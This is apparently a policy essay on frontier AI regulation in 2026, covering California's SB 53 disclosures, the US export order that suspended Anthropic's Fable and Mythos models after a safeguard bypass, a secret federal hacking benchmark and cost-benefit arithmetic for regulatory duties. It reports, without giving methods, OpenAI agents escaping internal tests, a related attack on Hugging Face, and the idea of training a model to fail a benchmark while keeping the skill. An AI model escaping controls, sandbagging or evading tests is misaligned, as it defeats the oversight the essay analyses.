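An audit would help with vague promises as well as broken ones. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. A framework could truthfully promise "monitoring" in either case. An auditor could find out how often the monitor misses something, which the public can't learn from reading the framework.

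John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is more favourable. Written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, it calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. ARI might agree, since it also calls SB 53 a good first step, but it objects that a federal law modelled on SB 53 might go unchanged for years, because Congress finds it much harder than California does to update a law.

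The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026, lead writer Scott Singer) also calls SB 53 a critical first step. It argues that California must build up the organisations that can test models and assess companies, and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI that automates AI research. It treats some basic design choices as still open after the first year, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

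Singer helped write the California report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another of the Carnegie authors, was one of its three leaders, so they are partly assessing their own idea. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and a third author now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' filings. They know the subject unusually well, but a legislature would also want a review by people with no stake in the approach.

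### What a later law could use

Lawmakers could already use this record to write a better disclosure law. The Hugging Face attack is direct evidence that California's definition of a reportable incident is too narrow. The uncertainty over OpenAI's 27 and 80 incidents is a good reason to define what counts as one incident and to require companies to report the number of test runs alongside the incident count. Regulators can also see from the published frameworks which safeguards several companies already accept, and make those a minimum for everyone.

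The record provides much weaker support for limits on what companies may train or release. To set such limits, a legislature would want to know how often models escape control under similar conditions, whether the promised safeguards work and how the companies compare. SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish any of this in a comparable form. The confidential summaries may contain some of it, but a legislature can't base a public argument on documents it hasn't seen.

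The state is due to begin publishing anonymised summaries of incident reports in 2027. The summaries may be short, and they will leave out the attack on Hugging Face if companies report only what the law requires.

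## What happened when the US government acted on a capability finding alone?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models. Officials acted on a finding about what people could get one of the models to do. They had no frontier AI law or published threshold to rely on, and nobody had shown that either model had harmed anyone.

### A secret benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and related skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are "covered frontier models".

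The order's measures for covered models are voluntary. A developer can give the government access to its model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government. The order explicitly does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't sue under it.

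This measurement is closer to harm than training compute is, but it covers only one kind of harm. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was bad at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that developers may decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also warns that gathering sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers.

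### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, when agencies still had more than seven weeks to finish the benchmark. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous requests, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government and the UK AI Security Institute were among those that had tested Fable's safeguards before launch.

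Within three days, the government had learned from Amazon researchers of a way around those safeguards. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw Fable and that Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). The privacy association IAPP reports that a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate.

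Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The Commerce Department regularly sends companies private letters of this kind, mostly about exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this letter stretched the law. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not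 an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

The choice of law also explains why the restriction applied to foreigners. Export law was the available tool, and it controls what foreigners can get. The finding included no evidence that foreigners were more likely than Americans to misuse Fable. A rule written for this danger would more naturally have restricted hacking requests from anyone.

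### What the finding proved

Anthropic judged the finding by what Fable had produced. It said the software vulnerabilities Fable had identified were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company later retested this, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also shown how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tried on that task could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small older model.

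Sacks thought the finding, a way past Fable's filters, almost had to be serious because of what those filters were meant to block. Fable was the same model as Mythos with filters added, and Anthropic itself had wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon.

The shared model lends some support to Sacks's argument, because only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities. But a narrow weakness in the safeguards doesn't show that there is a broad one. Anthropic had warned at launch that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, and if that is true, finding one is only weak evidence that a particular model's safeguards are dangerously weak. Suppose one model in ten has dangerously weak safeguards, and experts can find a narrow bypass in 99% of those models and 95% of the rest. Finding a bypass then raises the probability that a model's safeguards are dangerously weak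 from 10% to only 10.4%.

Testers could have run a better experiment by using the bypass on hard hacking tasks and comparing Fable's results with those of Mythos and an older public model. Sacks would have been right if Fable had done about as well as Mythos, but if it had done no better than the older model, the bypass would have added almost nothing to what criminals could already get. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, though the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

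Comparing new models with existing AI tools can make each one look harmless, but that problem matters less here. A regulator can learn very little about Fable from a result that a small model from an earlier generation can match.

The government may have had other evidence. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about Fable. If the suspicion was well founded, the order was easier to justify than it looked, but for reasons largely unrelated to Fable's safeguards.

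Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, and that some people suspected a political motive. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and the company was suing the department in a dispute over autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection, and published reasons would have given outsiders a way to judge that denial.

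### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos again. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned before Fable. This is understandable, because the government could vet a few organisations that defend critical infrastructure but not millions of Fable users. The decision shows that officials were weighing who would use a model as well as what it could do.

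The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. Sacks had said publicly that the government wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the bypass, and by then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked it in more than 99% of cases. The company also made several commitments:

- It will give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
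- It will tell officials quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for government testing and joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

It is hard to tell which of these were conditions for lifting the controls. Anthropic describes them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. In the passage of his letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick says only that a licence was "no longer required".

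Each side can cite the repair as evidence. Within three weeks, Anthropic blocked a technique that, by Sacks's account, it had refused to fix, so the pressure had an effect. But the new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, as Anthropic maintains, the filter is blocking those requests to prevent something that was never dangerous. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the department that issued the order, tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

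Nobody had agreed beforehand on how to judge the severity of a bypass. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a bypass lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily someone could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the June finding would score low on the first two. Anthropic lost the argument in June, so a scale it helps write needs outside review, but such a scale would at least have given both sides the same criteria.

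### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before the dispute over Fable had ended, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies.

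OpenAI could not explain how the government chose the customers. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, executives say that OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it. The general release was scheduled for 9 July, according to Holmberg (2026) in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, though it said a staggered release was not its preferred approach. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official also denied having given the company a "green light", saying it didn't need one. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's best models, so it had good reason to wonder what would happen if it refused.

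*What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), a commentary published on the day of the limited release, argues that the June executive order had created a licensing system in practice, whatever its text said. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it similarly in October. The events of June fit this description fairly well, except that OpenAI had to wait for approval without the published criteria, decision deadline and, usually, way to appeal that an ordinary licensing system has.

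### Objections to a measure nobody can see

Agencies finished the framework for the voluntary reviews around the 1 August deadline, and the White House decided not to publish it. People who attended briefings told Axios that the framework covered closed models, whose weights the public can't download, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

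The exemption for open models is a large gap, because nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, and the best ones are only months behind the closed ones. A capability test would at least treat equally powerful models alike.

Even the companies that took part were relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). A developer that can't look up the threshold can't prepare for it. If the NSA decides that a model is covered, the developer also can't show that the test contained faulty tasks or that testers misread the result. Both problems occur in ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI found serious faults in most of the SWE-bench Verified problems it audited, which was possible only because it could read the problems.

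Secrecy may also favour large companies. Nolan (2026) reports that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding who would get a head start. A company that helped edit a draft has a better idea of officials' concerns than a start-up, which has to guess.

Outsiders know even less. If the government lets a model through, they can't tell whether the model did badly on a hard test or well on an easy one. Conner adds that nobody outside knows whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the UK institute, one of the few bodies that publish independent results, might have to wait to run its tests. The US government's own evaluators had reportedly been told to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*.

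The framework was still secret in November despite pressure to publish it. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had asked the White House to release it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October, the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists among them a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified material, information protected by other laws and privileged internal documents.

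### The case for secrecy

The government has good reasons to keep a hacking test secret. A public set of tasks would show attackers which abilities the government considers most dangerous, and perhaps which systems it fears for most. The tasks could also end up in training data, as tasks from SWE-bench Verified did. A company that wanted to avoid the label could train its model to fail those tasks while leaving the underlying skill intact. Secrecy also lets the government test models on software flaws that it knows about but the public doesn't.

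Some policy researchers welcomed this approach. In published reactions to the June order, the think tank IAPS counted the classified benchmarks among the foundations the country would need as AI advances. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy described the benchmarks as a shift from public discussion of AI safety to operational assessment for national security.

These arguments justify hiding the test tasks, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding seven pages that presumably explain which models are covered, who decides and how long a review takes. An examination board keeps its questions secret before the exam but publishes the syllabus, the pass mark and the rules for appeals. The threshold score is the hardest part to publish here, because a developer could aim just below it. The government could instead publish a general description of the dangerous ability, as OpenAI does in its own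 framework, and keep the exact score secret.

Independent experts with security clearances could check the tasks and report publicly on whether the test was sound. The June order allows the government to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a limited review might not need a new law. In December, the White House said that leading AI companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Those auditors will monitor the safety of the companies' models, not check the government's benchmark.

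### Fast to impose, hard to correct

The government acted three days after Fable's release, and Anthropic complied the same day. By comparison, more than two years passed between the EPA's order on leaded petrol and the full court's decision to uphold it. Acting quickly is an advantage when a danger can spread as fast as a software exploit. If the bypass had given access to all of Mythos's abilities, waiting a few weeks for consultation could have been disastrous.

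The order was therefore defensible on weak evidence as a short emergency hold, but nothing in the public record tied it to a time limit or a particular test. The government could have imposed a two-week hold that expired unless testers showed that the bypass gave access to Mythos-level abilities. That would have been almost as fast, and it would have forced somebody to run the decisive comparison.

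The public evidence suggests a false positive but isn't conclusive. Anthropic described Fable as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and those users lost access for more than two weeks over a finding that much weaker models could reproduce. After the controls were lifted, no attack occurred that would confirm the officials' judgment about Fable, but the new filter was in place by then, so the absence of such an attack doesn't show that they were wrong.

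The same officials had asked whether people could misuse a model, but they missed the danger of what models might do while their developer was testing them. While the officials were deciding which customers could use GPT-5.6, OpenAI's agents were escaping from its internal tests, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Limiting outside customers could not have prevented that, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. Axios reports that the framework finished in August has no process for companies to report publicly on such incidents before a model's release.

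Anthropic had no formal hearing before it had to shut the models down. The government's letter gave no details of the national security concern, and the company said it had been given only verbal evidence. In practice, its appeal was to send engineers to Washington and negotiate. A company with Anthropic's money and contacts could do that, but a small developer might have lost its only product for much longer.

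Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop a release, but asked for a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security doubts that the Commerce Department can do much other than issue one-off private orders unless the government considers broader safety rules. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller improvement within existing export law: the department could publish the technical characteristics that make a model a concern.

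One Fable customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, went to court, arguing that the department had exceeded its legal authority. But the department lifted the controls before the end of the month, which made most of the company's request moot. An order this short can cause harm and end before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

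## How strong a duty can each kind of evidence support?

Suppose developers release 1,000 AI models, and 20 of them (2%) are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. It flags 18 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones, so a flagged model has an 18 in 116 chance of being dangerous, or about 15.5%. The numbers in this example are all invented.

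Suppose also that each dangerous model would cause 100 units of harm, and that either a safeguard or a ban would prevent all of it. A duty is worth imposing if

chance that the model is dangerous × harm the duty would prevent > cost of the duty

A flagged model's expected harm is 15.5 units, which is enough to justify a safeguard with a burden of 5 units but not a ban with a burden of 50. A model that passes the test has only a 2 in 884 chance of being dangerous, so its expected harm is about 0.2 units, too little to justify even the safeguard.

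Although the flagged model is probably harmless, the safeguard saves three times what it costs. A regulator who waited until the model was more likely than not to be dangerous would never impose the safeguard.

### What changes the answer

The table changes one invented number at a time and compares each duty with doing nothing.

| Change | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Expected harm | Safeguard (costs 5) | Ban (costs 50) |
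|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 15.5 | Worth it | Not worth it |
| A dangerous model causes 1,000 units of harm | 15.5% | 155 | Worth it | Worth it |
| The developer can withdraw the model in time to limit the harm to 20 units | 15.5% | 3.1 | Not worth it | Not worth it |
| The test wrongly flags only 1% of harmless models | 65% | 65 | Worth it | Worth it |
| The test catches every dangerous model | 17% | 17 | Worth it | Not worth it |
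| 20% of models are dangerous | 69% | 69 | Worth it | Worth it |

Reducing false positives does far more to justify a ban than catching the last few dangerous models. Most flagged models in the first row are harmless, and catching two more dangerous ones barely changes that proportion. Error rates also have to hold outside the laboratory. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own checks. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms.

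The calculation depends on whether the release and the duty can be reversed. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall published weights. A two-week hold is a reversible duty. If the loss from it is 2 units, a regulator can impose it on a flagged model and use the time for a second test. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, a model that fails both has a 62% chance of being dangerous, which is enough to justify the ban. In practice, both tests may be wrong for the same reason, for instance because the model recognises them, and the second result then adds much less evidence.

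A ban has to be better than the safeguard as well as better than doing nothing. If the safeguard prevents 80% of the harm, the ban costs another 45 units to prevent the remaining 20%. Banning a flagged model is worth that extra cost only if a dangerous model would cause more than 1,450 units of harm. The case for a ban therefore depends on both how well the safeguard works and how dangerous the model is.

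### Compute, tests and near misses

By the same arithmetic, training compute can support a duty to test but little more. Testing every model and adding the safeguard to those that fail would prevent an average of 1.8 units of harm per model, with safeguards costing about 0.6 units. The net gain of 1.2 units is less than the 2 units the test costs, so testing every model is not worthwhile. If 5% of the models above a compute threshold are dangerous, the gain from testing those above the threshold rises to 3.8 units per model, which exceeds the cost of the test. Requiring the safeguard for all of them without a test would only break even.

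A near miss can strengthen the evidence from a test. If dangerous models are four times as likely as harmless ones to have a certain kind of near miss, a flagged model that has one becomes 42% likely to be dangerous. That would justify a safeguard costing up to 42 units, but still not the ban.

Nobody knows these numbers for AI models, so people who see the same test result can assume different values and support very different duties. They may also disagree about who should have to supply the missing numbers, or whom to believe.

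### Agreeing on a condition in advance

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky proposed a way to avoid part of the disagreement. A developer commits to having certain protections ready if a model crosses a capability threshold, and to delaying the model if they are not. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Safety frameworks now usually contain if-then commitments.

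People can support the same commitment even if they disagree about whether such a model is coming soon. In the example, an optimist thinks 2% of models are dangerous and a pessimist thinks 20% are. The optimist expects 15.5 units of harm from a flagged model and the pessimist expects 69, so both should accept a safeguard with a burden of 5 units. If no model ever gains the ability, the commitment imposes almost no burden.

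The optimist and the pessimist would still disagree about the ban. If-then commitments work best for moderate duties and give the least guidance in the hardest case, when a model has crossed the threshold and no adequate protection exists. In that case, a company that has promised to delay faces its largest loss, and the evidence is often uncertain enough to dispute. Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic, whose policies follow this model.

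### Who has to prove the danger

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

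Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who examined the model.

The best argument for this draft is the June order, in which the same department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without publishing its reasons. A judge would have demanded evidence and heard the company's reply. A ban is also the most burdensome duty, so it is reasonable to require the strongest evidence for it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft as a translation of ideas the company had promoted for months. The blogger Mowshowitz quotes him as adding that it left out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law (*Anthropic Does Not Understand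 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

The strength of the duty that a capability test can support depends largely on how judges would read "imminent". The test shows what a model could do, but not whether anyone is about to do it. If a dangerous model would cause 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm avoided by blocking a flagged model is about three times the loss from blocking it, even though the flagged model is probably harmless. But if judges took "imminent" to mean "probable", the government would lose a case over that decision.

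Safety advocates think the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the court would have to consider how a blocking order would hurt the developer, its users and the public, but would not be told to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. This omission may matter only in close cases, because a judge who had just found an imminent risk of 50 deaths would probably consider that risk anyway. Calvin's more serious objection is that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, which would leave the federal route as the main one.

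Hashim also criticises the draft because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. If the first version of the law turned out to be too weak, Congress would have to pass another. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of the bill.

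About six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive asked for much more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a federal law:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test these models, and the government could block their release, internal use or training.
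3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
5. The law would limit how fast abilities advance. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes this as a set of capability thresholds that would block models without matching gains in safety and security.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei would let the government, after a well-defined administrative process, block a model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". An unacceptable risk doesn't have to be imminent, so this standard could cover a 15% chance of a very large harm. In an administrative process, an agency usually decides first and the company can then go to court. Under the October draft, the government would have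 had to win in court before it could block anything.

As with the "cannot rule out" standard, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. A developer could release a flagged model with a 15.5% chance of being dangerous if the government had to show that danger was likely, but not if the developer had to rule danger out. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, accepted the developer's burden in principle on the day Amodei's essay appeared. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Altman and Brockman proposed that developers prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of ability.

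Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days requires only evidence that a model is much more capable than its predecessors. That is a weak sign of danger, but it may be enough for a temporary duty, especially one that gives testers time to find out more. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety and security research, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, and Amodei notes that the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Each would lose less if the law made them all wait. Chinese developers would not have to wait, so Amodei proposes tighter restrictions on their access to chips and data centres.

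Defining the duty could be harder than justifying it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a rule against AI improving AI would cover an ordinary coding assistant that speeds up a training program. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, so a broad definition would stop almost all their work, while a narrow one would be easy to avoid. Lorica is generally wary of new regulation but considers a short delay to complete safety tests a reasonable compromise.

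### Trust in companies and in the state

David Sacks, who had defended the June order, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help established companies keep competitors out. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If the assessments and audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, and one with $50 million would spend 40%. Sacks added that such a system could not work for the many small models that businesses customise for themselves.

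Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most of those small models would be exempt. Sacks is right that a start-up trying to reach the frontier would still face the full cost. Exempting small models is also risky, because one that anyone can download and modify may be dangerous and have few safeguards left. Lawmakers can't fully satisfy both Sacks and the advocates who worry about small models.

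*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to government approval. Under liability, no official has to predict harm, and a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. But a company can't pay more than it has. If a dangerous model causes 100 units of harm and its developer can pay only 20, the expected bill for a flagged model is 3.1 units, so the developer would save money by skipping the safeguard that costs 5. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, although he is one of Anthropic's sharper critics.

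Other critics share Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic but want more public control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in rules that slow everyone down. That is a reason for someone else to write the rules, though it doesn't make them wrong. Amodei also thinks self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could put the public at risk.

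The choice of evaluators raises the same issue. The October draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Lorica compares them to the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities while the banks selling those securities paid them. The fee rule would not remove this conflict of interest, since a strict evaluator could still lose next year's contract. Licensing, as in the FRONTIER Act, would help only if people trust the government that grants the licences.

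Distrust of the state probably explains much of the October draft. Hashim sees it as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had singled it out. A company with that experience would naturally want a judge to decide. But the same protection would also apply when a reasonable official tries to restrain a reckless competitor.

### Disputes that better evidence could settle

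Some of the disagreement is about facts. Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for systems much smarter than people. In the example, Amodei thinks the safeguards prevent nearly all the harm, while Mowshowitz thinks they may prevent very little. If Mowshowitz is right, cheap safeguards are no alternative to a ban. Today's tests can't settle this because such systems don't exist yet.

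Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want to make society better at withstanding harm instead of relying mainly on control over models. For example, a hospital with working backups recovers from a cyberattack whichever model the attacker used.

This argument's strength depends on how many dangerous models are beyond a regulator's reach. In the example, 20 dangerous models would cause 2,000 units of harm. If half of them come from developers abroad who ignore the rules, the test and the safeguard prevent only 900 units. Measures that halve the damage from every dangerous model would prevent 1,000, and nobody would have to identify the dangerous models. Doing both would leave 550. These resilience measures also weaken the case for a ban, because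 they reduce the expected harm from a flagged model to about 8 units.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI's effects on society will be slowed because people and organisations change more slowly than AI does. But the same slowness would also delay resilience. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI may take as long to repair its security, while a criminal gang can use a new tool without waiting for approval. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, so their position is compatible with temporary limits on models while defences improve.

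They also plan to test repeatedly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents had written. The case for Amodei's waiting period will become stronger if later agents succeed and weaker if they keep failing.

The consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits want the courts to act without waiting for such results. On 12 November 2026 they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

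These warnings deserve some weight because the people who gave them see results that outsiders don't. But a warning about AI in general doesn't distinguish between the 20 dangerous models in the example and the 980 harmless ones. Halting all 1,000 would cause a loss of 50,000 units to prevent a loss of 2,000. That would be worthwhile only if each dangerous model caused more than 2,500 units of harm. Human extinction would exceed any such figure, so the plaintiffs' position is coherent if the danger is real and nothing less than a halt would reduce it. Amodei rejects the second condition and calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. If the plaintiffs won by relying on such warnings, executives could also become more reluctant to warn the public.

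More specific warnings would be better evidence. VandeHei and Allen mention an earlier Axios report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Because that belief is about particular models, which independent testers could examine, it would be a good reason to order tests and hold the models back until the results came in, but a poor reason to ban every advanced model.
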